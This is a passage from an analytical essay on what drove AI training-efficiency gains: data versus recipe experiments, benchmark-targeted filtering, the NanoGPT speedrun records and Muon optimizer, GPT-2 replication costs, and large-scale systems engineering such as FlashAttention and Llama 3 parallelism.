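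At 10^19 FLOP, the compute multiplier was 12.0 for the change in data and 3.7 for the change in recipe. On a log scale, data accounts for 66% of the combined gain and the recipe for 34%, a ratio of about 1.9 to 1. Patel and Han put the advantage of data at 3.24 times because they divided the first multiplier by the second.

This supports Millidge, but the experiment leaves out the largest algorithmic gains. It doesn't measure the switch from LSTMs, because every recipe uses a transformer, or Chinchilla scaling, because Patel and Han found the best split between parameters and data for the old recipes too. They also used one tokenizer throughout, and OLMo 2 is not a mixture-of-experts model. The 3.7 therefore measures only six years of refinements to the transformer. The experiment also covers only part of the work on data. The corpora are mostly different selections from Common Crawl, with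 no synthetic text, no material written by experts and few new sources.

The measured importance of data also depends on which old dataset is the baseline. Millidge had suggested The Pile, a popular corpus that combines web pages with code, patents, legal opinions and scientific papers. In Patel and Han's runs, models trained on The Pile did much worse than those trained on the older OpenWebText, so using The Pile as the baseline would have made data look even more important.

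### Why the two gains don't multiply

Separate gains of 12.0 and 3.7 would multiply to about 44 if they are independent. But Patel and Han also compared the 2019 pair directly with the 2025 pair and found a joint improvement of 1.57 times a year, or about 15 times over six years. Even the upper end of their error range, 1.65 times a year, gives only about 20.

They also report that data and recipe hardly interact. In their grid of scores at 3.16 × 10^18 FLOP, adding one effect for each corpus and one for each recipe accounts for 88% of the variation. This is compatible with the result above, because effects that add in benchmark points need not multiply in compute, as an invented example shows.

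| | Score at 10^18 FLOP | Score at 10^19 FLOP | Compute multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old data, old recipe | 37.5 | 40.0 | 1 |
| Old data, new recipe | 37.5 | 42.5 | 3.2 |
| New data, old recipe | 40.0 | 45.0 | 10 |
| New data, new recipe | 40.0 | 47.5 | 10 |

At both budgets, making both changes raises the score by exactly the sum of the separate gains. The old model reaches 40 points with 10^19 FLOP. With only the new data, reaching 40 points takes 10^18 FLOP, a compute multiplier of 10. If scores rise linearly with the logarithm of compute, it takes 10^18.5 FLOP with only the new recipe, a multiplier of about 3.2. With both changes it still takes 10^18 FLOP, because the new recipe adds nothing at that budget. The joint multiplier is therefore 10, whereas the product of the separate multipliers is 32.

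To calculate a compute multiplier, researchers in effect ask how well the improved model does on a smaller compute budget. Combining more improvements shrinks that budget further, and each improvement may help less at the smaller budget.

The gap also affects how credit is divided. If both separate figures use the 2019 pair as their baseline, the new recipe gives a factor of 3.7 with the old data but only about 1.25 (15 divided by 12) with the new data. The new data give a factor of 12 with the old recipe and about 4 with the new one. A Shapley decomposition of the logarithms assigns 72% of the credit to data and 28% to the recipe.

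These percentages are imprecise. Patel and Han ran each cell of the grid only once, and the GPT-NeoX recipe did better than the older GPT-2 recipe at every budget except the largest, where it did worse. They attribute this to noise in the benchmarks, which is plausible. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) used the same ten benchmarks and repeated its largest runs three times. For some corpora, scores on most tasks had a standard deviation of up to 2 points between runs that differed only in random starting values and data order.

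### Gains that depend on the benchmark

The 12-fold gain is also specific to OLMES. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), from researchers at Apple, shows how much the choice of benchmark matters. In the largest runs, they trained 7-billion-parameter models on 1.4 trillion tokens, either from a lightly cleaned web corpus or from the part of it that the DCLM classifier rated highest.

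| Benchmark | Lightly cleaned | DCLM filter | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (academic and professional knowledge) | 54.6 | 63.1 | +8.5 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 77.8 | 81.4 | +3.6 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 60.5 | 60.4 | −0.1 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 43.8 | 43.4 | −0.4 |
| WebQuestions (facts people search for) | 25.6 | 24.4 | −1.2 |
| Average of all ten benchmarks | 63.3 | 64.8 | +1.5 |

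More than half of the total improvement comes from MMLU. Results on HellaSwag alone would suggest that the filter doesn't help.

The Apple researchers then deliberately chose text that resembled the benchmarks. They ranked web pages by their similarity to practice questions from ten benchmarks, trained a classifier to imitate the ranking, and kept the top 10% of the text. They fitted scaling laws to more than 500 models trained with up to about 10^22 FLOP, a thousand times the most compute Patel and Han used. The targeted data had an average compute multiplier of 4.7 over the lightly cleaned text. In one of the two web corpora, the multiplier was 10.4 for ARC-Easy, 9.5 for PIQA (questions about everyday physical tasks) and 5.2 for MMLU, but only 1.8 for WinoGrande, which asks what a pronoun refers to. OLMES includes all four of these benchmarks, so its average combines tasks with very different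 multipliers.

Part of that gain came with losses in other abilities. On 39 benchmarks that the filter had not targeted, the model averaged 44.2, compared with 46.3 for a model trained on the ordinary DCLM data. The researchers argue that other data work has the same effect more slowly, because developers try a filter, look at the benchmark scores and adjust. Li's team worked this way, choosing the classifier's examples by testing candidates against benchmarks. Some of the 12-fold gain in Patel and Han's experiment therefore probably comes from a better fit to this kind of test. Refinements to the recipe offer developers fewer opportunities to fit one kind of question.

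Targeting does not explain all of the gains. When the Apple team aimed the filter at the 39 other benchmarks, the model still did at least as well on the original ten as one trained on the DCLM data. Li's team removed the MMLU questions they could find in DCLM-Baseline and trained a model on the rest, and the MMLU score rose from 51.8 to 52.7. DCLM-Baseline's gains on MMLU are therefore unlikely to come from memorized answers.

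### Filtering at larger scale

The largest training runs use about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, according to *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026), which is about 50 million times as much compute as Patel and Han's largest runs used. Over the part of that range that researchers have tested, rankings of datasets at smaller scales predict rankings at larger scales fairly well. In *DataComp-LM*, the scores of 400-million-parameter models trained on ten datasets correlated at 0.84 with the scores of 7-billion-parameter models that used nearly 300 times as much compute. Magnusson and colleagues trained 1,050 models on 25 corpora and found that rankings at 150 million parameters correctly predicted which of two corpora would be better at 1 billion parameters about 80% of the time. Their 150-million-parameter models used slightly more compute than Patel and Han's largest runs.

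Filtering still helps in larger runs where good text is plentiful. *TBDFiltering* (2026) trained several sizes of Google's Gemma 3 on 172 billion tokens, and the models trained on filtered text did clearly better on eight common tasks than those trained on a random sample.

But the best filter becomes looser as compute grows. In the Apple experiments, keeping only the top 3% of the text was best at 10^20 FLOP, and keeping the top 30% was best at 10^23. The fitted rule is

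F = 4 × 10^−5 × C^0.25

where F is the percentage of tokens to keep and C is training compute. It reaches 100% at about 4 × 10^25 FLOP, which is below the budget of the largest current models. The researchers warn that the formula may fail near that limit. They also found that the best filter loosens much more slowly when a model of fixed size trains on more text, which is how developers make models that are cheap to run.

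Mohri's team tested whether large models need filters at all. They took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, made five filtered versions, and trained models of 15 million to 1 billion parameters on each for many passes. The smallest model always did better with most of the filters than without them. For models with 330 million parameters or more, the unfiltered sample eventually gave a lower loss than every filtered version. Larger models could even learn from pages whose words the researchers had shuffled at random, since a page containing "France" and "Paris" still links the two. The researchers suggest that large models, unlike small ones, have enough capacity to learn from bad text without disturbing what they learn from good text.

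These results don't mean that developers should stop filtering now, because the larger the sample, the more compute it takes for unfiltered text to win. With a 1-billion-parameter model, unfiltered text won after one pass through a sample of 670 million tokens, but only after ten passes through a sample of 10 billion. Extrapolating to all 240 trillion tokens, Mohri and colleagues predict that raw text will overtake RefinedWeb, which is filtered with simple rules, at around 10^30 FLOP. That is some 2,000 times the largest current compute budget. The Apple team's much lower figure is compatible with this prediction, because their "unfiltered" text had already passed through the simple rules. It may soon make sense to drop the strict classifier but keep the simple rules.

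### When good text runs out

Strict filters leave too little text, which is one reason to use looser ones. DCLM-Baseline keeps 3.8 trillion of 240 trillion tokens. Under Chinchilla scaling, a model with a trillion parameters would need about 20 trillion tokens, or more than five passes through the dataset. Developers now usually train on far more tokens per parameter than that. Muennighoff and others found that the returns from repeating data diminish after about four passes.

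The right number of passes over the training data depends on model size, training length and subject matter. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) presents a scaling law in which four passes are right only for models of about 3 billion parameters near the Chinchilla ratio, and fewer are right for larger models or longer training. *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026) tested code, mathematics, Wikipedia and medical text, and found that models could generally benefit from more repetition of text that was easier to predict.

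Developers therefore have to trade quality against repetition. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) found that better text gave a lower loss when the number of repetitions was equal. But when the best 1% amounted to only 26 million tokens, using a looser filter worked better than repeating that small set. *InfoLaw* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that giving more weight to the best sources can make a model worse if it trains for long enough. Its formula predicted the loss of runs of up to 7 billion parameters and 425 billion tokens with an average error of 0.15%. These runs used roughly 2 × 10^22 FLOP, which is large for a published data experiment but about 28,000 times less than the largest training runs.

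Labelling text by quality is an alternative to discarding the worst of it. *Introspective X Training* (2026) labelled each text with its quality so that the model could learn the difference. Models trained only on the top tier got worse beyond 10^21 FLOP. Models that also trained on the lower tiers did better, and their advantage grew with compute.

This suggests that the gain from strict filtering, which is a large part of what Patel and Han measured, shrinks at the scale of leading models. Some of the gains from newer recipes probably grow with scale, since Patel and Han think these recipes matter mainly because they make larger amounts of compute usable. For example, the extra normalization in OLMo 2 helps keep large runs stable. Even at Patel and Han's small scale, the GPT-3 recipe became unstable on The Pile. The 66% share for data is therefore more likely too high than too low for large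 models trained on public web text, but nobody has run the crossed experiment at a large enough scale to show by how much.

In the Epoch AI essay, Ho doubts that either scale-dependent recipes or better data is enough on its own to explain software progress. Models improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute, which Ho thinks better data explain more easily than scale-dependent recipes do. But some studies still found very fast software progress after trying to exclude distilled models and synthetic data.

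### More text or better text

In *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, Gundlach argues that the quality of the data mattered less than how developers used them, citing attempts to reproduce GPT-2. Andrej Karpathy matched the HellaSwag score of the largest GPT-2 model with fewer than 30 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, compared with about 100 billion in the original run, and matched the smallest model's score with fewer than 10 billion. Gundlach thinks OpenAI could have trained GPT-2 much more efficiently with more text of the same quality and the right training length, since it had probably gone through its small dataset about ten times and had not chosen the best amount of data for each model. Gundlach therefore attributes only a two- to fourfold gain to quality alone, compared with the three- to tenfold gain suggested by the token counts.

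That fits the estimate for better datasets in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, but Patel and Han's result is harder to reconcile with Gundlach's range. At 10^19 FLOP and 20 tokens per parameter, a model trains on about 6 billion tokens, fewer than the roughly 9 billion in OpenWebText. If the best ratio in their runs was close to 20, OpenWebText did not need repeating, so repetition can't explain the 12-fold gain. Differences in content, including a better fit to the benchmarks, are the more likely cause.

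Gundlach's argument also takes less credit away from data work than it seems to. Choosing the right amount of text for a model is an algorithmic idea, but someone still has to collect and clean the additional text. If OpenAI's main problem in 2019 was that its dataset was too small, it needed data work to fix that.

These causes are hard to tell apart afterwards, as a comparison of older models shows. A commenter on Byrnes's essay compared the HellaSwag scores of the Gopher model family, which DeepMind trained in 2021, with those of Pythia and Cerebras-GPT, which other groups released in 2023. Gopher reached the same scores with roughly a tenth of the compute, although it was older and followed Kaplan's inefficient scaling rule. The commenter found no algorithm in the Gopher paper that would explain the gap and took the gap as an example of a tenfold gain without distillation or synthetic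 data.

Byrnes replied that the data could explain the difference. Gopher's dataset, MassiveText, contained a huge collection of news and 2.1 terabytes of books, about 20 times as much book text as The Pile, which the other two families used. Better tuning or unpublished methods at DeepMind could also be responsible. Patel and Han's later experiment makes the data explanation more likely, because it held the training recipe fixed and models trained on The Pile did badly. Training models with the same recipe on both datasets would settle the question, but MassiveText is not public.

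## What public training-speed records show

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public competition in which everyone trains on the same text and may change nearly everything else, whereas the data experiments changed only the text. Each record comes with its code and a description of what changed, so outsiders can trace the sources of a large gain step by step.

### The rules and some of the records

Competitors race to train a small language model on one machine with eight Nvidia H100 GPUs until its loss on held-out pages from FineWeb is 3.28 or lower (a perplexity of about 27). The target comes from Karpathy's replication of the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. That replication took 90 minutes on eight A100s, an older chip, and cost about $20 (Willison, 2024, *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20*). The same run takes 45 minutes on H100s, which is the competition's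 starting point.

Keller Jordan, who runs the competition, sets out the rules in its code repository, *Modded-NanoGPT* (2024). Entrants may change the architecture, the optimizer, the batch size or the length of the passages, but not the stream of training tokens. Runs vary by chance, so entrants must submit enough of them to show, at a significance level of 0.01, that the average loss meets the target. In January 2025, when the record was 2.99 minutes, someone finished in 2.77 minutes with a better tokenizer, but the result didn't count because a new tokenizer changes the tokens.

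According to METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, 36 contributors had set 77 records by March 2026 and cut the training time to 1.43 minutes (about 86 seconds), 31 times faster than at the start. Some of the early improvements were large. The record fell further to 77.34 seconds in June 2026, according to Wang (2026).

| Record | Main change | Minutes before | Minutes after | Speed-up |
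|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Tuned learning rate, rotary position encoding | 45 | 31.4 | 1.43 |
| 3 | Muon optimizer | 31.4 | 24.9 | 1.26 |
| 5 | QK-norm and three other changes | 22.3 | 15.2 | 1.47 |
| 6 | Muon's extra work divided among the GPUs | 15.2 | 13.1 | 1.16 |
| 7 | New version of PyTorch | 13.1 | 12.0 | 1.09 |
| 12 | FlexAttention | 7.2 | 5.03 | 1.43 |

Record 7 came entirely from systems work, nearly all of it done by the developers of PyTorch, the software library in which most researchers write neural networks. The contributor installed version 2.5, which made the same training run 9% faster. Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025) turned the first 21 records into a test for AI agents in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, but left this one out because it contained no change to reproduce. They also reran the other records on their own machines and got nearly the same times.

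Record 5 is harder to classify because the competition timed four changes together. Three changed the model. They were QK-norm, which rescales the two sets of vectors that a transformer compares to weigh earlier tokens, a squared version of ReLU, and starting some layers' weights at zero. The fourth was systems work, which padded the table of word vectors to a size that suits the hardware.

FlexAttention is a PyTorch tool that turns custom attention patterns into fast code. The contributor used it to replace passages of 1,024 tokens with sequences of about 64,000. METR calls the tool sophisticated but the contribution shallow, because it consisted mostly of switching to the tool. The contribution combined an algorithmic change with a systems change, and neither would have been much use without the other.

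### Where Muon came from

Muon is the speedrun's best-known product. During training, an optimizer computes an update for each matrix of parameters. Any such update G can be written as

G = U S Vᵀ

where U and V contain directions and S contains the size of the update along each direction, known as its singular values. In transformers a few directions usually dominate. Muon replaces G with something close to UVᵀ, which gives every direction about the same size. Its inventors speculate that this helps because the small directions also matter for learning.

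Calculating U and V exactly would be far too slow. Muon instead scales G so that no singular value exceeds 1, and then repeats the following step five times:

X ← aX + b(XXᵀ)X + c(XXᵀ)²X

Each step turns a singular value s into a·s + b·s³ + c·s⁵, where a = 3.4445, b = −4.7750 and c = 2.0315. A value of 0.1 becomes 0.34, then 0.99, 0.71, 1.11 and 0.71. Values of 1 and 0.01 both end at about 0.70, so five steps remove a hundredfold difference. The steps use only matrix multiplications, which GPUs do very quickly, and they work in 16-bit arithmetic. Jordan puts the extra time at less than 2%.

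Jordan found many of Muon's design choices by experiment in an earlier speedrun on small images. Jeremy Bernstein and Laker Newhouse had recommended this kind of iteration in a draft paper as a way to compute Shampoo, an older matrix-based optimizer. The developers of the large Chinese models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 have since adopted Muon, and PyTorch now offers both Jordan's version and one from the Chinese company Moonshot.

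A competition also offers some protection against the weak baselines that distort many published comparisons. If a better-tuned AdamW could match Muon, anyone could replace Muon with AdamW and claim a record. Seven researchers set the next twelve records, and all of them kept Muon. The protection is weaker at the start, when few people have tried. Record 2 cut the time by 30% with little more than a better learning rate and a standard position encoding, so the original baseline was far from well tuned. Muon's 1.26-fold speed-up came after those changes and is close to what Wen's team measured on small models.

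### Known ideas and new ones

METR used an AI coding tool to help label every record by depth and origin. A shallow change might adjust a setting or install a library, a moderate one takes expertise, a deep one is a novel or non-obvious idea, and a breakthrough is original research that others adopt widely (METR's example is Muon). The origin label shows whether contributors imported an idea unchanged, adapted it, or invented it during the speedrun.

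Shallow and moderate changes contributed a factor of about 21 to the 31-fold speedup, or 89% on a log scale, while changes classed as deep or better contributed a factor of only about 1.5. Imported ideas contributed a factor of 6.7 (roughly 55% on a log scale), adapted ideas 3.0 (roughly 32%) and invented ideas 1.6 (roughly 14%).

Those labels describe what the contributor did and are weak evidence of how much ideas matter in general. Rotary position encoding and QK-norm count as imports because other researchers had already invented them. The early speedrun consisted largely of updating a 2019 design. If the whole 31-fold gain were new progress, the rate would be about 6.5-fold a year. Spread over the seven years since GPT-2, it is about 1.6-fold a year, the same rate Gundlach derives from the speedrun.

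As contributors ran out of published ideas, they had to find more of their own. Muon was the only invention in the first 20 records, but a third of the later records were inventions. The figures imply that, on a logarithmic scale, inventions supplied about 9% of the early gain and about a third of the later gain. Progress also slowed greatly. The first 20 records made training 15 times faster in under eight months, while the next 57 took more than a year to double the speed again.

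The labels are subjective, however. METR counts Muon as invented, although it builds on Shampoo and on Bernstein and Newhouse's suggestion. Moving that record to "adapted" would reduce the contribution of inventions from 1.6 to about 1.3. METR also treats another record as an invention, although it combines a 2017 technique with one from DeepSeek to add information about pairs of neighbouring tokens to each layer.

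### Fewer operations or faster ones

A shallow change can be either an algorithmic idea or systems work, so METR's figures don't show which mattered more. Gundlach had a language model assign each record to a single category and found that architecture (activation functions, skip connections and similar choices) contributed the most. He then had AI tools estimate how many operations each record used, and found that nearly all of the saved time came from doing fewer operations. Everything else, such as better use of the chips, sped up training by a factor of only about 1.1 over the whole competition.

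Jordan's figures allow a rough check. By February 2025, training time had fallen 15-fold, from 45 minutes to 3, and the number of training tokens had fallen 13.7-fold, from 10 billion to 0.73 billion. Tokens were therefore processed only about 1.1 times as fast as at the start, and most of the speed-up came from learning more from each token.

This net figure understates the systems work. Records 6, 7 and 10 (which switched some calculations to a 16-bit format) appear to be entirely systems work, and their speed-ups multiply to 1.33. If the time per token improved by a factor of only 1.1, the other changes must on balance have made each token slower to process. Muon, for example, helped the model learn more from each token but added calculations, and dividing those calculations among the GPUs in record 6 made training 16% faster. Some of the systems work made better algorithms fast enough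 to be worth using, and a before-and-after comparison of speed leaves out that contribution.

Systems engineering also accounted for a larger share of the time saved later on. In *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, a contributor who made many of the changes in the autumn of 2025 lists sixteen improvements and the rough time each saved. The ten machine-learning improvements saved about 19 seconds in total and the six engineering improvements about 9, so engineering supplied about a third of the savings. Those 9 seconds were only about 5% of the training time by then, which is compatible with a small overall multiplier from engineering.

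Several items on the list could have gone in the other column. One of the largest machine-learning items saves about 4 seconds by updating the input and output tables only on every other step. This is a systems gain, because the GPUs exchange the gradients for those tables half as often. Counting it as engineering would raise engineering's share to nearly half. Conversely, one engineering item reduces the number of operations. Multiplying a matrix by its own transpose gives a symmetric result, so the program calculates half of it and copies the rest. Another engineering item saved 1.5 seconds by changing the number of certain parameters from 64 to 56 or 72, and the contributor isn't sure why it worked.

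The machine-learning items include some real ideas, such as a "smear" module that gives each token direct access to the one before it. Attention can do this too, but it uses more compute than such a simple operation needs. On average, the model learned to add 7% of the previous token's vector to the current one. The module is similar to the Canon layers that Allen-Zhu tested on far larger models, and the two results support each other.

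So the classifications are compatible. Most of the speed-up came from applying ideas that were already published, and most of those ideas changed the model or the way it learns. This is evidence that engineering matters only if "engineering" includes the skilled application of known algorithms. It is poor evidence that systems work in the narrower sense matters.

Part of the reason is that Karpathy's code already used FlashAttention and other hand-optimized routines in 2024, so the competitors had little left to gain from the hardware. Byrnes guesses in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that such optimizations might speed up a careless first implementation 20-fold, but one that people had already worked on for months only about threefold. Such gains are limited because utilization can't exceed 100% and a number can't take up less than one bit. Training on eight GPUs in one machine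 also avoids most of the communication problems and breakdowns of a run on thousands.

### Larger models and failed attempts

Jordan says some of the speedrun's methods probably won't scale to larger models, particularly those that impose extra structure on the network. But in a test at 1.5 billion parameters, a scaled-up version of the code from October 2024 matched the largest GPT-2 on HellaSwag for $233. Karpathy's replication cost $576 at the same GPU price, about 2.5 times as much. By then the small model trained about 3.4 to 3.8 times as fast as its baseline, so much of the gain remained after a twelvefold increase in size, though the two comparisons use different measures of success.

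Gundlach likewise found that the gains looked similar in small and medium models, though slightly larger in the small ones. None of the speedrun's changes seems to have an advantage that grows steeply with compute, the way the transformer's does. Because the competition fixes the scale, a change that helped only at a thousand times the compute would never set a record, so competitors have no reason to look for one. The speedrun is therefore better evidence about refinements than about the ideas that made the largest difference in the retraining experiments.

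The list of records omits failed attempts. In a follow-up study, METR (2026) interviewed two people who had set 25 of the first 82 records between them. Both had spent most of their time on ideas that didn't work, and one of them said the bottleneck was "ideas, not compute". The six records they described in detail took an average of 24 hours each, for a combined gain of 9.8%. One interviewee recalled tinkering for about 20 hours before one record showed any promise, and spending about 20 more on dead ends around another.

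METR also had a language model estimate the work behind each record from its code. By this estimate, invented changes took about eight times as much effort as imported ones for each 1% gain in speed. The figure counts only the contributor's hours, not the work of the people who first had the imported ideas, so it isn't a strong argument for borrowing ideas. The estimates are also rough. For one record, the model's estimate was about 7 hours, but the contributor remembered spending 40, mostly on reading and experiments that left little trace in the code.

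### What it costs to train GPT-2

The speedrun excludes better data and most of the systems work done before 2024. Several people have included both by comparing the original GPT-2 with later replications. OpenAI trained the largest version of GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, in 2019. Karpathy estimates that this cost about $43,000, based on 32 of Google's TPU v3 devices running for 168 hours at $8 per device per hour.

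In July 2024 Karpathy reproduced it on one eight-H100 machine in 24 hours for $672, as Best of AI's *Let's reproduce GPT-2 (1.6B)* (2024) recorded. Gundlach divides up the saving by first removing the parts with a known cause. He estimates that peak computing speed per dollar had improved about tenfold and that the replication needed a third as many operations, thanks to better data and fewer repetitions of it. With an original cost of $43,000 to $50,000, the remainder is

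43,000 / (10 × 3 × 672) ≈ 2.1 to 50,000 / (10 × 3 × 672) ≈ 2.5

Better use of the hardware would have to account for this remainder. Gundlach warns that the inputs could be off by a factor of four, which is enough to eliminate it.

The tenfold hardware gain is probably too high, because it assumes a peak of 1,979 trillion operations a second for the H100. For 16-bit arithmetic, Nvidia quotes that speed for matrices in which half the entries are zero, and ordinary training reaches at most half of it. Correcting for this lowers the hardware gain to about 5.5-fold and raises the remainder to between 3.9 and 4.5. Systems work would then have saved more than the better data did over those five years.

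Whitfill's estimate of the systems contribution is much larger. METR cites his figure of a 707-fold speed-up since 2019 on fixed hardware, which includes faster processing from 16-bit arithmetic and FlashAttention. It puts his rate for savings in operations at roughly 1.6- to 1.7-fold a year, which compounds to between 27- and 41-fold over seven years. The remaining factor of 17 to 26 must come from faster processing, which therefore accounts for between 43% and 50% of the total speed-up on a logarithmic scale.

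The two estimates differ partly because Whitfill measures how much faster training became on the same hardware, while Gundlach compares what people paid. Old 32-bit code leaves most of a modern GPU's speed unused, so switching to 16-bit arithmetic counts as a huge software gain in Whitfill's estimate. Google's chips already supported 16-bit arithmetic in 2019, so much of the same improvement is either absent from Gundlach's estimate or counted as part of the hardware. Multiplying Whitfill's 707 by the growth in the chips' 16-bit speed would count some of the improvement twice.

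By January 2026, a model that beat the original GPT-2 could be trained for $73, about 600 times cheaper than in 2019, or 2.5 times cheaper each year. *Beating GPT-2 for <<$100* (Karpathy, 2026) reports that this model, nanochat, had a higher average score across 22 benchmarks after about three hours of training on eight H100s. Karpathy credits better hardware, software, algorithms and data without dividing the saving among them, but Byrnes offers a split.

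| Source of the saving | Factor | Log share |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper computing power | 6 | 28% |
| Better learning algorithms | 5 | 25% |
| Software optimizations | 2.5 | 14% |
| Better data | 8 | 33% |

The hardware factor comes from a published trend. The others are guesses that multiply to the right total, and Byrnes says he didn't check them in detail. The large share for data is plausible because the target is a set of knowledge and reasoning questions, and nanochat was trained on FineWeb-Edu's educational pages. Patel and Han, who also used benchmarks, likewise found a larger gain from data than from recipes.

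Karpathy's two replications allow a rough test of the split, because both ran on eight H100s and used FineWeb-Edu. The time fell from 24 hours to about 3, so better algorithms and systems work made training nearly eight times faster in 18 months, with little contribution from new data. Byrnes's factors for algorithms and optimizations multiply to 12.5 for all seven years. That leaves a factor of only about 1.6 for the first five years, which is less than even Gundlach's lower estimate for better use of the hardware alone. If better data saved a factor of 3, as Gundlach assumes, rather than 8, its log share of the saving apart from hardware would be about a quarter instead of 45%. The comparison is loose, since the two replications had different benchmark targets and Karpathy had not fully tuned the first.

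Most of nanochat's improvements came from the speedrun, but not all of the speedrun's methods worked in nanochat. Karpathy often tested ideas on a smaller model that trains in five minutes, and many but not all of them also helped the larger model. The best value of one optimizer setting changed with model size, so Karpathy concluded that such settings should be checked at the final scale.

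## Systems engineering in large training runs

In the speedrun, better use of the chips made training only about 1.1 times as fast, but each run used a single machine. Developers of leading models train on thousands of chips for weeks. Those chips lose time waiting for data from memory, results from other chips and repairs, and much of systems engineering aims to reduce these delays.

### What utilization is worth

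The formula for FLOP utilization is

U = (tokens per second × operations per token) / (number of chips × peak speed of each chip)

Utilization counts only the operations that the model requires, so repeating work doesn't raise it. *MLSYSIM* (2026) gives the example of a Google run on 6,144 TPU v4 chips. The chips performed 57.8% of their peak number of operations, but utilization was 46.2%, partly because the program recalculated some intermediate results to save memory.

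For N parameters, D tokens and G chips of peak speed P, the 6ND rule gives a training time of

T = 6ND / (G × P × U)

Meta's report *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) states that the largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 16,384 H100 chips, with 41% utilization on passages of ordinary length. The reference page *Llama 3.1* lists 15.6 trillion tokens of training data, and NVIDIA rates the H100 at a peak of 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second. From the parameter and token counts, the run needs 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which matches Meta's figure. At 41% utilization, the chips together perform about 6.6 × 10^18 useful operations a second, so training takes 5.7 million seconds, or 66 days.

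At half the utilization, the run would take 132 days, or Meta would need another 16,384 chips to finish on time. This calculation ignores interruptions and assumes a constant number of chips, although Meta used 8,192 for part of the run. Doubling utilization therefore cuts chip time by a factor of 2, while the modern transformer refinements that Gundlach's team tested together brought a factor of 1.33.

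### Memory traffic and FlashAttention

An H100 can perform about 300 operations in the time it takes to read one byte from its main memory. Large matrix multiplications use each number many times, which keeps the chip busy. Normalization and activation functions do only a few operations on each number, so the chip mostly waits for data. Engineers therefore combine several such steps into one kernel, a small program that runs on the chip, so that the chip reads and writes the data once instead of at every step.

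Attention used to be especially wasteful. A standard program compares the tokens in a passage with one another, writes the table of scores to main memory, reads it back to turn the scores into weights, and reads the weights to average the tokens' values. For a passage of 8,192 tokens, the table has 67 million entries, far too many for the small, fast memory next to the chip's processors, and a layer can contain dozens of these tables.

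FlashAttention never writes out the full table. It cuts the calculation into tiles that fit in the fast memory and carries only running totals from one tile to the next. Suppose a token assigns weights of 1, 3 and 6 to three other tokens, whose values are 10, 20 and 30. The first tile covers the first two tokens and gives a total weight of 4 and a weighted sum of 70. The second tile adds 6 to the weight and 180 to the sum. The result is 250 divided by 10, or 25, exactly what the full table would give. The real weights are exponentials of the scores and could become too large to store, so the program also rescales its totals whenever a tile contains a new highest score.

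During the backward pass, the step that works out how to correct the model's errors, FlashAttention recalculates the tiles instead of storing them, so it does more arithmetic than the standard method but still finishes sooner. This is why Sanderson and colleagues measured a compute multiplier of only about 1 for it. FlashAttention also made much longer passages practical, because its memory use grows in proportion to the length of the passage rather than the square of the length.

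### Dividing a model among chips

During training, each parameter typically takes up about 16 bytes, including its gradient and optimizer state. A model with 405 billion parameters therefore needs about 6.5 terabytes. An H100 GPU has 80 gigabytes of memory, so storing all of this takes at least 81 GPUs, before the model processes any text.

*Scaling Llama 3 Training with Efficient Parallelism Strategies* (Chu, Xie et al., 2025) explains how Meta divided the work. Tensor parallelism splits individual matrices among chips, which must constantly exchange results, so Meta kept each group of eight chips within one server. Pipeline parallelism assigns successive layers to different groups, and Meta used 16 groups, or 128 chips, to hold one copy of the model. Data parallelism runs 128 copies on different text and combines their results after each step, which accounts for all 16,384 chips. For passages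 of 131,072 tokens, Meta added context parallelism, which splits each passage among chips.

A pipeline leaves chips idle, because the last group has nothing to do until the first results reach it, and the first group waits at the end. Engineers call this idle time a bubble. Relative to the time spent computing, it is

(p − 1) / (v × m)

where p is the number of groups, m the number of small batches that pass through the pipeline in each step, and v the number of separate stretches of layers that each group handles. With 16 groups, 16 small batches and one stretch per group, idle time equals 94% of computing time. If each group handled eight short stretches, it would be 12%, although the chips would have to pass results along more often.

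Adding chips makes the problem worse. Meta kept the batch at about 16 million tokens per step because batch size is part of the training recipe. When it doubled the number of chips from 8,192 to 16,384, each copy of the model got 16 passages per step instead of 32, and utilization fell from 43% to 41%. Some remedies changed the model itself. Chu and colleagues describe removing one layer each from the first and last groups, which have extra work. This is why Llama 3 405B has 126 layers instead of 128.

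Assigning machines at random in a 512-GPU cluster can make training two to three times slower because of network congestion, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). A single slow chip can also hold up thousands of others, and Meta had to write tools to find such chips. Its engineers saw training speed vary by 1 to 2% over the day because the chips slowed down in the midday heat.

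### DeepSeek-V3 and low-precision arithmetic

Mixture-of-experts models save arithmetic but are harder to run efficiently. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (Tao, Bhagia and colleagues, 2026) explains that the chips still have to store, synchronize and update every expert, even those a given token doesn't use. In early tests at the Allen Institute for AI, adding experts slowed training even though the useful work per token hardly changed.

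DeepSeek faced this problem with restricted hardware. Its H800 chips resemble the H100, but to comply with regulations, their links within a server carry 400 gigabytes a second instead of 900. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) estimates that communication between experts would have taken about as long as the computation. DeepSeek's engineers wrote a pipeline schedule, DualPipe, that lets chips compute on one batch while they exchange data for another, and they report that nearly all of the communication overlapped with computation.

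DeepSeek also changed part of DeepSeek-V3's architecture, the routing of tokens to experts, solely to suit the hardware. Each token goes to 8 of 256 experts, which are spread over eight servers. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes a rule that limits each token to experts on at most four servers. A token crosses the slow network between servers once for each server it goes to, and faster links inside that server then carry it to the experts, so the rule halves the worst-case traffic on the slow network.

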